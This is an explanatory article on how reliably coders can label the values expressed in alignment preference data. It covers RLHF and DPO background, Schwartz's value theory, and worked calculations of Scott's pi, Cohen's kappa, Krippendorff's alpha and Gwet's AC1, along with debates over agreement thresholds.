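# How Reliably Can Annotators Code the Values Expressed in Alignment Preference Data?

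## What does it mean to code the values in preference data?

Preference data are records of people choosing between answers written by a language model. Each record, called a preference comparison, holds a prompt and two responses. A person called the preference annotator has marked one response as better. Developers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and they train models on many thousands of such pairs. Some researchers later label the values that the text in these pairs expresses, such as honesty, care or justice. This labeling is called value coding. The people or models that do it are coders, and each label they assign is a value code.

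Developers use preference comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model to what people prefer. In the classic version the developer first trains a separate reward model, which gives a number r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. The usual starting point, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

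P(chosen beats rejected | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)]))

Training adjusts r until the chosen responses tend to get higher scores, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods use which response won but not the annotator's reason for preferring it. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that existing methods also treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote.

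In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks whether to tell their elderly father about a grave diagnosis he doesn't yet know he has. Response A urges full disclosure, while Response B suggests first asking the father what he wants to know. The annotator marks B as better. Training on this comparison makes a model slightly more likely to answer like B, but the record doesn't show whether the model is being taught honesty, respect for the father's choices, or kindness.

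### Why anyone does it

One reason to code these values is to audit the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) coded a sample of a public Anthropic dataset because hardly anyone had examined which values such data pass on to models. Before a model is released, this kind of audit can show its developer that the data contain, for example, a great deal about supplying information and very little about justice.

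A newer reason to code values is to select training data by value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They searched six existing preference datasets for pairs in which one response was clearly more aligned with a given value than the other. They assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and dropped the other 17 because public preference data contained too few examples. They then trained a separate model on each value's pairs and measured how its adherence to the other values changed.

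The 49 sets did not overlap. Under a rule like that, the diagnosis comparison can help train a model on honesty or autonomy, but not both, so someone or something has to choose. The choice matters because training on one value can shift others in unwelcome ways. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. If a developer trains a model on comparisons that teach empathy but are coded as honesty, they will check for the wrong side effects.

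### Coders, codebooks and units

Value coding is a form of content analysis, the method communication researchers use to turn texts into data that other people can check. The researcher writes a codebook that defines a set of categories, with rules and examples, and divides the material into units that each receive a code. Coders then code the units independently. With preference data, the researcher must decide what counts as a unit, since a code could apply to the prompt, a single response or the difference between the two responses.

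*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of value labelling in short Russian texts, defines the coder's task as recognising the value expressed in the situation. Under this definition, the label does not depend on the coder's own preference or on whether the situation is morally acceptable. A coder who believes that families should always tell the truth can still code response B as autonomy.

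The coder also doesn't try to reconstruct what the writer had in mind. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, stress that classification in content analysis is independent of both the author's intentions and the readings that particular audiences arrive at. This puts the coder in a slightly odd position, because meaning arises when somebody reads a text and is not a property of the text alone, as its word count is. Codebooks are meant to narrow the possible readings by fixing the concepts, supplying background knowledge and specifying which cues justify which code.

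Coding is judged by its reliability and validity. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders working independently assign the same codes to the same material. Validity is the degree to which the codes measure what they are meant to measure. Codes can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a codebook required coders to mark every response containing "I'm sorry to hear that" as expressing care. Two coders would agree almost perfectly, but their codes would show only which responses contained that stock phrase.

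Whether validity can exist without reliability is more contentious. The methodologist Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, gives the standard reasons for worrying about reliability. Unreliable data lower the chance of reaching valid conclusions and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. Content analysts therefore conventionally treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for validity. They attribute all disagreement to coder bias, meaning personal habits in applying the rules, or to random error, such as hitting the wrong key. Baden and colleagues reject this view, arguing that some texts support more than one classification, so coders can disagree without either making a mistake. Advice about a dying parent is likely to include such texts.

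If coding is meant to show what a preference dataset teaches, valid codes should also track what a model learns from it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. The team tested whether values with similar written descriptions had similar effects in training, and found a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation reached 0.45 with the best methods based on a model's internal activations, which the team recorded on responses that supported or opposed each value. So two coders can apply the same clear definition of honesty identically and still be unable to predict well what else will change in a model trained on the pairs they selected.

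### Agreement on the winner, agreement on the code, and the annotators' own values

Papers about preference data often report agreement, nearly always on which response is better. For example, in *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards this figure as a lower bound because these are the easier items.

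Agreement varies widely across other datasets. It is often measured with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 dataset, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for HelpSteer2's successor.

None of these numbers measures how well coders agree on values. Four annotators could split evenly on which response they prefer in the diagnosis comparison while two coders both write "autonomy" for response B. Or all four could prefer B while the coders disagree about whether it expresses autonomy or care. In some datasets, only one of these two kinds of agreement can be measured. PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so, as Jha notes, no two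 annotators rate the same item and their agreement is undefined. Two coders could still read the same PRISM conversation and compare their codes.

Annotators' own values are another separate matter. Psychologists usually measure people's values by asking them. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues gave 6,059 people in ten countries short portraits, each describing what some person wants or finds important, and asked how similar that person was to themselves. A choice between two chatbot answers is much weaker evidence of the chooser's values. The annotator may have preferred one answer because it was better written, or may have been following instructions, since developers often give annotators a rubric to apply.

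The Community Alignment dataset comes closer to recording personal values. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the dataset's 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to choose by their own opinion rather than by a rubric, and to talk with the model about something related to their values. Even with such instructions, annotators may have no preference to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that their responses often represent no genuine preference, drawing on evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

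A value code on the diagnosis comparison is therefore a claim about a text. It does not show that the annotator cares about autonomy, and the coder who assigns it does not have to care about autonomy either.

### Where the codes come from

A research team can take its list of values from an existing theory or draw one up from the material it is coding. Coders most readily borrow the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. His list of ten is meant to cover the core values that cultures around the world recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

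Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, rest on similar motives, so a person can pursue both at once. Values far apart tend to conflict. For example, pursuing personal success (achievement) can get in the way of helping others who need it (benevolence). The 2012 revision by Schwartz and colleagues divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, splitting self-direction, for instance, into freedom of thought and freedom of action.

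The circle helps in comparing coders because it shows roughly how far apart their labels are. A coder who writes "tradition" where a colleague writes "conformity" is closer to agreement than one who writes "stimulation". But Schwartz has held from the start that the circle is a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and that the lines dividing it are arbitrary. The 2012 paper refers to "fuzzy boundaries" between the ten values. Coders using a codebook built on these values therefore have to draw sharp lines that aren't in the theory.

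Drawing labels from the data avoids forcing text into predefined categories. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to name the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in 308,210 ordinary user conversations, not preference comparisons. This produced 3,307 distinct labels, including many that few established lists contain, such as "logical coherence". It also split familiar values by context, so autonomy appeared as "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "patient autonomy".

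The drawback is a very long list of labels, three quarters of which appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Two people choosing freely among thousands of labels would often pick different words for the same thought, and a researcher would then have to decide which differences matter. The team did group its labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, and the chance of two coders matching would differ at each level.

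### Three defensible codes for one comparison

Honesty is a reasonable code for the diagnosis comparison. The user's question is about telling the truth, response A argues for telling it, and response B never recommends lying. How much the two responses differ in honesty depends on what the coder thinks honesty requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people define even truthfulness, a value they seem to agree on, in conflicting ways. If honesty means volunteering the facts, A is the more honest response, and the annotator's choice of B counts against honesty. If honesty only rules out deception, the two responses are equally honest, and the annotator must have chosen B for another reason.

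Autonomy is just as reasonable a code, since B leaves the decision to the man who is ill. A coder could even find autonomy in A, because people can't plan the last months of their lives without knowing that they are the last. Care fits too, since B is gentle with a frail man and does not press on him news he may not want. A careful coder could support any of these readings with words from the responses.

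Whether different readings count as disagreement depends on the codebook. With labels like those in *Values in the Wild*, "honesty", "patient autonomy" and "elderly welfare" are three separate codes, and three coders who chose one each would all disagree. Schwartz's scheme has no code for honesty. The older survey behind the theory includes "honest" as an item, and Schwartz and colleagues found that it grouped with "helpful" and "forgiving" in the caring part of benevolence. A coder who sees honesty and a coder who sees care would then both write "benevolence" and agree perfectly, even though their readings differ.

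Autonomy is harder to code. The obvious code is self-direction, but the theory defines self-direction as a goal people have for themselves, and B is about respecting someone else's freedom to choose. A strict coder might code that as benevolence too, and then all three readings would get the same code.

A research team could also simply rule that any response which suggests asking a person what they want expresses autonomy. Coders who follow the rule will agree on this comparison every time. Baden and colleagues describe the risk of forcing agreement this way as "buying reliability at the cost of validity". The data would no longer show that one of the coders still sees care in response B.

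## How is agreement between coders measured, and how much is enough?

The simplest measure of agreement between coders is percent agreement, the share of labels that match. It is hard to interpret because coders who were only guessing would also match some of the time. Methodologists have devised dozens of coefficients to address this problem. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, mention a comparison of 43 of them and propose Krippendorff's alpha as the standard. Published studies also use Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa.

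### Two coders and a hundred responses

Suppose two coders read the same 100 model responses and give each one a single code: autonomy, care or honesty.

| | Coder 2: autonomy | Coder 2: care | Coder 2: honesty | Total for coder 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: autonomy | 40 | 8 | 4 | 52 |
| Coder 1: care | 6 | 25 | 2 | 33 |
| Coder 1: honesty | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Total for coder 2 | 49 | 35 | 16 | 100 |

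The matches lie on the diagonal and add up to 75, so percent agreement (also called observed agreement, or Ao) is 0.75.

How good an agreement of 0.75 is depends partly on the number of codes. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two coders choosing at random would agree on half the items with two codes but only a third with three. A team can therefore raise its agreement by merging codes, even if its coders read no more carefully. If it combined autonomy and care into a single code, the 14 disagreements between those two codes would disappear and agreement would rise to 0.89.

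It also matters how often the coders use each code. Artstein gives an extreme case, a search for passages about renaming genes, which made up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two coders who marked completely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text.

### What would coding by chance look like?

The classic coefficients for two coders all use one formula:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

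Ae is expected agreement, the share of matches that chance alone would produce. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance the coders could have reached, and the numerator is how much they did reach. The result is negative if coders match less often than chance. The coefficients calculate Ae differently because there is more than one way to model coding by chance.

The crudest assumption is that a coder picks every code equally often. With three codes, that makes Ae 1/3, and the resulting coefficient, called S, is 0.625 for the example. S rises when unused codes are added to the codebook, which is awkward for anyone working with a long list of values. Adding seven values that neither coder ever used would lower Ae to 1/10 and raise S to 0.72, even though the labels stayed the same.

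**Scott's pi** avoids this by estimating chance from the labels the coders actually used. It pools them: of the 200 labels in the example, 101 are autonomy, 68 care and 31 honesty, or shares of 0.505, 0.340 and 0.155. If both coders drew labels at random in these proportions, the chance that both drew the same code k would be the square of its share, p(k)². So:

Ae = Σ p(k)² = 0.505² + 0.340² + 0.155² = 0.395

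pi = (0.75 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.587

**Cohen's kappa** gives each coder a separate set of proportions. Coder 1 used autonomy 52% of the time and coder 2 used it 49% of the time, so by chance both would write it 0.52 × 0.49 of the time. Summing over the codes:

Ae = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k) = (0.52 × 0.49) + (0.33 × 0.35) + (0.15 × 0.16) = 0.394

kappa = (0.75 − 0.394) / (1 − 0.394) = 0.587

The two results are the same to three decimals because each coder used each code about as often as the other did. When coders differ in how often they use the codes, kappa is higher than pi, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider a serious fault. Suppose that in all 25 disagreements, coder 1 had chosen autonomy over care or honesty, and care over honesty. Pi would stay at 0.587 because the pooled labels would be unchanged, but kappa would rise to 0.598. A systematic difference between coders is evidence that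 the coding is unreliable, so it shouldn't improve the score.

Cohen used separate proportions to allow for each coder's personal leanings. That makes sense for measuring how far two particular coders agree given their habits, but less sense for judging whether someone else could reproduce the data. The two methods usually give similar values, but Artstein and Poesio cite a recommendation to report both, from work in which the choice between them put results on different sides of an accepted threshold.

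**Krippendorff's alpha** works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.25. De is the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools all the labels, as Scott did, but then works out how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ if the first were not put back before drawing the second. With n labels in total, of which n(k) are code k:

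De = 1 − Σ n(k) × (n(k) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

De = 1 − (101×100 + 68×67 + 31×30) / (200×199) = 0.608

alpha = 1 − 0.25 / 0.608 = 0.589

The difference from pi arises only because the first label is not put back before the second is drawn, and it approaches zero as the sample grows. The coders disagreed about 41% as often as they would have by chance.

Merging autonomy and care raises percent agreement from 0.75 to 0.89 but doesn't improve any of these three coefficients. Alpha falls slightly, from 0.589 to 0.582, because one code now covers 85% of the labels and the coders would match very often by chance. Heavily lopsided data cause other difficulties, and some statisticians prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for them.

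### More coders, missing labels and near misses

With three or more coders there is no longer a simple yes or no for each response. **Fleiss' kappa** counts pairs of coders instead. If n(i, k) of the c coders give response i the code k, agreement on that response is:

agreement on i = Σ n(i, k) × (n(i, k) − 1) / (c × (c − 1))

Suppose three coders read response B in the diagnosis comparison, which suggests asking the father what he wants to know. Two write "autonomy" and one writes "care". One of the three pairs of coders matches, so agreement on this response is 1/3. Ao is the average of this agreement over all responses. Ae is the sum of the squared shares of the codes, pooled over all the coders, as for pi. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more coders. Artstein and Poesio attribute the confusing name to historical accident. If a paper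 reports "kappa" without saying which one, readers can't be sure how it corrected for chance.

Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, so coders don't all have to label every unit. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders label 12 units, but 7 of the 48 labels are missing. The calculation uses every pair of labels that two coders gave to the same unit, and weights the pairs so that each unit counts in proportion to its number of labels. A unit with only one label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha for the example is 0.743.

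The calculations so far have counted every mismatch equally, but alpha can also weight mismatches by how far apart the labels are. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five coders who rated 40 newspaper articles on how they presented a political challenger, using a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when the steps were treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks, because most disagreements were only one step apart. The weighted kappas for preference ratings in the previous section weight mismatches in a similar way.

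Autonomy, care and honesty have no natural order, so this does not help with the worked example. Schwartz's ten values are arranged in a circle, and Krippendorff gives a version of alpha for such categories. On a circle of U equal steps, a disagreement between labels d steps apart has weight sin²(180° × d/U). With ten steps, a disagreement between neighbours such as tradition and conformity would count as about a tenth of a full disagreement, and one between opposite values would count in full. The formula assumes equal steps, which a team would have to justify. The team should also choose the weighting before seeing the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick the version with the higher score.

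### Where to set the bar

Content analysts usually cite Krippendorff's thresholds. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) quotes the rule from his textbook that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the makers of the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, takes the same two figures from the textbook's 2019 edition, along with the advice to aim for 1.000 even if nobody reaches it.

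The rule's stated purpose is to ensure that two or more scholars could interpret the data in similar ways. In his guide for ATLAS.ti users, Krippendorff says that an analyst should ideally be able to tell from a code what the text was like. For example, someone who sees "autonomy" in a spreadsheet should be able to say roughly what the response did. He also had a more practical reason for choosing 0.8, having observed in 1980 that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the coding's reliability was below that.

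If the overall frequencies of the codes in the worked example stayed the same, the two coders could disagree on at most 12 of the 100 responses and still reach the 0.800 threshold, and on at most 20 to reach 0.667. They disagreed on 25, so by Krippendorff's rule their codes can't support even tentative conclusions.

Other researchers would be more forgiving. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a set of labels for values of kappa:

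| Value | Landis and Koch's label | Krippendorff's rule for alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight | reject |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | reject |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | reject |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | reject below 0.667; tentative conclusions from there to 0.800 |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect | rely on the data |

The worked example would count as "moderate" agreement. A study with a coefficient of 0.64 could truthfully report "substantial" agreement under Landis and Koch's convention while failing the other outright. Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald and colleagues note, but tens of thousands of papers have cited them.

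McDonald and colleagues also examined 251 qualitative papers in human-computer interaction, published at two conferences between 2016 and 2018, that described their analysis. Only 32 reported a measure of agreement, and six of those gave a bare percentage. Eleven papers described their agreement with words like "substantial", "satisfactory" or "fair to good", which are vague enough to defend almost any number. One paper with a kappa of 0.54 presented the figure as a sign that its codebook was meaningful but not too restrictive.

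Krippendorff's thresholds are conventions too, and McDonald and colleagues say that the field has adopted such cutoffs without strong empirical evidence. They are still the better default for value coding because they link the level of agreement to whether researchers should rely on the data, draw only tentative conclusions, or not use the data. The right threshold also depends on the stakes. ATLAS.ti advises stricter criteria where a result could endanger someone's life. A team that is only looking for ideas can accept more error than a developer that uses the codes to decide what a widely used model learns. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers set a target and justify it, perhaps publicly, before they start coding. This makes it harder to present a disappointing 0.61 as a success afterward.

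### How precise is the figure?

A coefficient calculated from a sample is an estimate that would differ somewhat with another sample of responses, and a confidence interval shows this uncertainty. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new random sample from the pairs of labels, calculates alpha each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the 40 newspaper articles, 10,000 draws gave an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the estimate of 0.76. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.700 was about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.800 was 95%, so the data would very likely meet a minimum requirement of 0.700 but not one of 0.800.

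For the worked example, a rough standard error is:

√(Ao × (1 − Ao) / N) / (1 − Ae) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) / 0.605 = 0.072

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.73. The coders clearly fall short of 0.800, but the sample is too small to show whether they would reach 0.667 over the whole dataset. With 400 responses and the same pattern of labels, the interval would narrow to about 0.52 to 0.66, which would indicate that they fall short of 0.667 too.

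Papers sometimes report instead that agreement was significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this test as irrelevant. It can rule out random coding, but what matters is how far the coders are from perfect agreement. In the example, alpha is about eight standard errors above zero, which is highly significant, yet a quarter of the labels conflict.

How many responses a team should double-code depends on how many codes there are and how rare they are. For two coders and four equally common codes, ATLAS.ti, citing Krippendorff, gives minimums of 139 codings to test for an alpha of 0.800 and 81 to test for 0.667, both at the 5% significance level. Values are not equally common in practice, and rarer codes require larger samples.

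The same page gives a rule of thumb that the sample should be big enough to produce at least five agreements by chance for each code. In the worked example, chance would produce about 26 agreements on autonomy (100 × 0.505²) and 12 on care, but only 2.4 on honesty. So 100 responses are too few to judge the honesty code, and the team would need a little over 200. A value that appears in 5% of responses would need 2,000. A codebook with dozens of values, most of them rare, would therefore need a lot of double coding, and a single overall coefficient can easily hide how little is known about the rare values.

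### What the coders may share

A large sample doesn't help if the coders were not independent. A reliability test is meant to find out whether other people could produce the same data from the same instructions, and Krippendorff's conditions for reliability data follow from that purpose. The coders in the test stand in for those other people, so they must not have any information that later coders would lack.

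Coders should work only from the same written instructions and should not discuss the coding with each other. Their qualifications should be common enough that a team elsewhere could find similar people, and the team must be able to describe any training they receive so that others can repeat it. These requirements rule out much normal research practice. Krippendorff warns that agreement comes out deceptively high when coders are close acquaintances, have a stake in the results, get thorough but undocumented training, or settle their doubts by consensus. For example, two PhD students who designed a value codebook together and have argued about it for months may agree very well, but much of what they agree on could be missing from the codebook.

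In their own study, McDonald and colleagues sorted 650 papers by whether qualitative methods were the main approach. After the team had discussed the criteria, two co-authors both coded a first batch of 30 papers and agreed on all of them. They then coded another 70 separately, disagreed on seven, and calculated a kappa of 0.849 and an alpha of 0.85. They were right to do this before discussing the disagreements and dividing up the remaining papers. If they had calculated alpha on the labels they settled on together, it would have been 1 however often they had disagreed at first. Even so, two co-authors who had already discussed the criteria probably agreed more than two strangers with the same written rules would have.

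The responses matter as much as the coders. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample of the material, or something close to it, and for units that are independent of each other. A team that tests its coders on clear-cut cases will overstate how well they do on the rest. With preference comparisons, independence needs some thought, since the chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their content. A coder who misreads the prompt may get both wrong. Coding 100 responses from 50 comparisons therefore gives less information than coding 100 responses to different prompts. (If coders also decide for themselves which passages to code, the team needs a different version of alpha, which Krippendorff has worked out too.)

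Agreement between independent coders is evidence of what Krippendorff calls replicability or, in work with Hayes, reproducibility. Stability is whether the same coder gives the same labels when coding the same material again later. It is weaker evidence of reliability, since a person can apply an eccentric reading consistently. If a team runs one language model twice over the same comparisons with the same instructions and gets matching codes, it has measured stability, but not whether a person, or even a different model, would code them the same way.

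Accuracy, a stronger standard than either, means that the codes match a trusted answer key. Krippendorff notes that such keys rarely exist, and that if one covered all the material, there would be no need to code it. For value codes, it is hard to say what the key would be. A team can ask a philosopher or a psychologist to label some of the comparisons, but then it has to explain why that person's reading of the diagnosis comparison should overrule another careful reader's. In practice, reproducibility is usually the best evidence a study can offer.

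### Is agreement the wrong test?

Some researchers who interpret texts think agreement between coders is the wrong standard for their work. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke are known for developing thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in interviews and other material. Their paper *One size fits all?* begins with a reviewer who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias, a demand they think misunderstands their method. In their version, reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher has no fixed codebook and develops codes as the reading deepens. They see the researcher's background as a resource for understanding the text rather than a contaminant, and consider a second coder neither required nor necessarily desirable. They call measuring reliability in this kind of work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

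This argument has some merit. A reader who has looked after a dying parent might notice that asking a sick man what he wants to know already tells him that there is something to know. Response B, which seemed to leave the decision to the father, has in a sense made part of it for him. A codebook written in advance would probably have no place for this insight, and a second reader's failure to notice it would hardly be a reason to discard it. McDonald and colleagues add that pressing for agreement can exclude the views of people whose perspective is already marginal, and that coders who assign the same code may still understand it differently, which no coefficient can detect.

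But Braun and Clarke do not reject reliability tests for all research. They distinguish their own reflexive approach from one in which several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement, and from a middle group that uses a codebook but doesn't usually treat agreement as a mark of quality. They want reviewers to judge each by its own standards. They also object when researchers who claim to follow the reflexive approach count how often each theme occurs. So they are closer to the content analysts than they first appear, since both think a personal reading should not be reported as percentages.

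Value coding of preference data nearly always produces either a frequency count, as in the audit by Obi and colleagues, or a set of selected training pairs, as with Liu and colleagues. McDonald and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretive work, say there is a strong argument for measuring reliability when findings depend on frequency counts, and they also recommend it when a team applies codes fixed in advance. Readers of a published percentage can't question the coder about every response, so they have to assume that another coder with the same instructions would have produced much the same data.

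Similar totals are not enough to justify that assumption. In the worked example, coder 1 found honesty in 15% of the responses and coder 2 found it in 16%, so each figure would seem to confirm the other. But they agreed on only 10 of the 21 responses that at least one of them coded as honesty. A developer that trained one model on coder 1's honesty examples and another on coder 2's would be using substantially different data under the same label.

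## Why can the same codes look both reliable and unreliable?

Coders can agree on nine labels out of ten and still get a chance-corrected coefficient close to zero. This happens when nearly all the labels are the same, which is common in value coding because most values are rare in any one dataset.

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, for example, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. These situations are not preference comparisons, and annotators checked GPT-4's labels instead of assigning their own. For each of 698 listed items, three annotators judged whether the item was relevant to its situation. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073.

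### Reconstructing the answers

The judgment was a yes or no. Sorensen and colleagues define relevance as a two-way classification, and they use the percentage of people who marked each item as relevant. The two published figures are therefore enough to work out roughly how the annotators answered. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the expected agreement:

Ae = (Ao − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.903 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) = 0.895

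With two possible answers, the agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the more common answer. An expected agreement of 0.895 implies that 94 to 95% of the answers were the same, presumably "relevant". Annotators answering at random in that proportion would have agreed on 89.5% of the items, while the actual annotators agreed on 90.3%.

Annotators rarely gave the less common answer, and when one did, a second annotator gave it too only about 12% of the time, compared with 5.5% by chance.

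Another check in the same study has the same problem. Annotators rated the quality of GPT-4's output for about 3,000 situations, and 97% of their individual answers were "good". All three annotators chose "good" for 91% of the items, which Sorensen and colleagues cite as evidence of quality. But three people who each answered "good" at random 97% of the time would also all choose "good" for 91% of the items (0.97³). Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappa of 0.04 to the skewed data and consider the raw agreement quite high.

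### Equally good coders, very different coefficients

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) explains this by imagining coders who are as good at recognising a trait when it is present as at ruling it out when it is absent. Their percent agreement doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but their pi and kappa do.

Suppose two coders decide whether each response expresses justice, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5% of the time. (The last column gives Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, explained below.)

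| Share of responses that express justice | Percent agreement | Scott's pi | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, but their codes are much less useful in the last row, where pi is far lower. If 10 responses out of 1,000 express justice, each coder will find nine or ten of them and wrongly mark about 50 others. An audit based on these codes would report justice in 6% of the responses when the true figure is 1%, and most of the examples in a training set for justice would not express it. Real coders may raise fewer false alarms about rare values than this model assumes, but if they don't, pi should fall.

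Artstein and Poesio defend low coefficients on skewed data because coders who use one label almost indiscriminately will agree often and usually be right, so reliability depends on whether they agree on the rare label. They show that pi and kappa for a rare code roughly equal the share of one coder's uses of it that the other coder matches. If two coders each find justice in 20 of 1,000 responses and agree on 17 of them, pi is 0.85. If they agree on only 8, pi is 0.39. Percent agreement would look excellent in both cases, at 99.4% and 97.6%.

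So a rare code can still be reliable. So can a very common code, such as supplying information, if coders agree on the few responses that lack it.

### Is the low figure a paradox?

Gwet thinks the fault lies with the coefficient. He follows Cicchetti and Feinstein, who in 1990 described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree on the other seven, so percent agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and argues that pi and kappa estimate chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common.

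AC1 uses a different model of chance. A rater either knows the answer and gets it right, or guesses, and guesses fall evenly on the two categories. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the labels are spread, using 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the labels are split in half and 0 when they are all the same. Half of the cases that involve a guess should end in agreement, so:

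Ae for AC1 = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

For the relevance judgments in *Value Kaleidoscope*, this gives an expected agreement of about 0.105 instead of 0.895, and:

AC1 = (0.903 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105) = 0.89

Sorensen and colleagues also report agreement on two other judgments about the same items. The AC1 column below is calculated from the other two columns and assumes that all three judgments were yes or no.

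| What the annotators judged | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the value is relevant | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.89 |
| Whether the explanation is good | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.80 |
| Whether the "supports" or "opposes" label is correct | 0.860 | 0.345 | 0.82 |

Relevance is the least reliable of the three by kappa and the most reliable by AC1.

Krippendorff does not accept that there is a paradox. In his account, alpha falls to zero when observers can't distinguish among the units or when they label them at random. He has also argued that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. If every annotator marks every value as relevant, the labels are identical whether every value was relevant or nobody read them.

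Researchers have argued about reliability coefficients for years. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, by Zhao, Liu and Deng, lists 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in the coefficients, and Krippendorff replied sharply. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) accuses him of arbitrarily redefining reliability, which his critics take to mean simply the degree of agreement between coders. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013.

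Krippendorff has the better argument for value coding, because people use value codes to tell responses apart, and a high AC1 does little to show that the codes can do this. Annotators who answered "relevant" at random 94.5% of the time would get an AC1 of 0.88, almost the same as the real annotators' 0.89. Gwet could reply that these annotators are not guessing in his sense, since his guessers split their answers evenly. But crowdworkers who notice that the right answer is nearly always "relevant" could easily start giving it by habit, and their AC1 would still be high.

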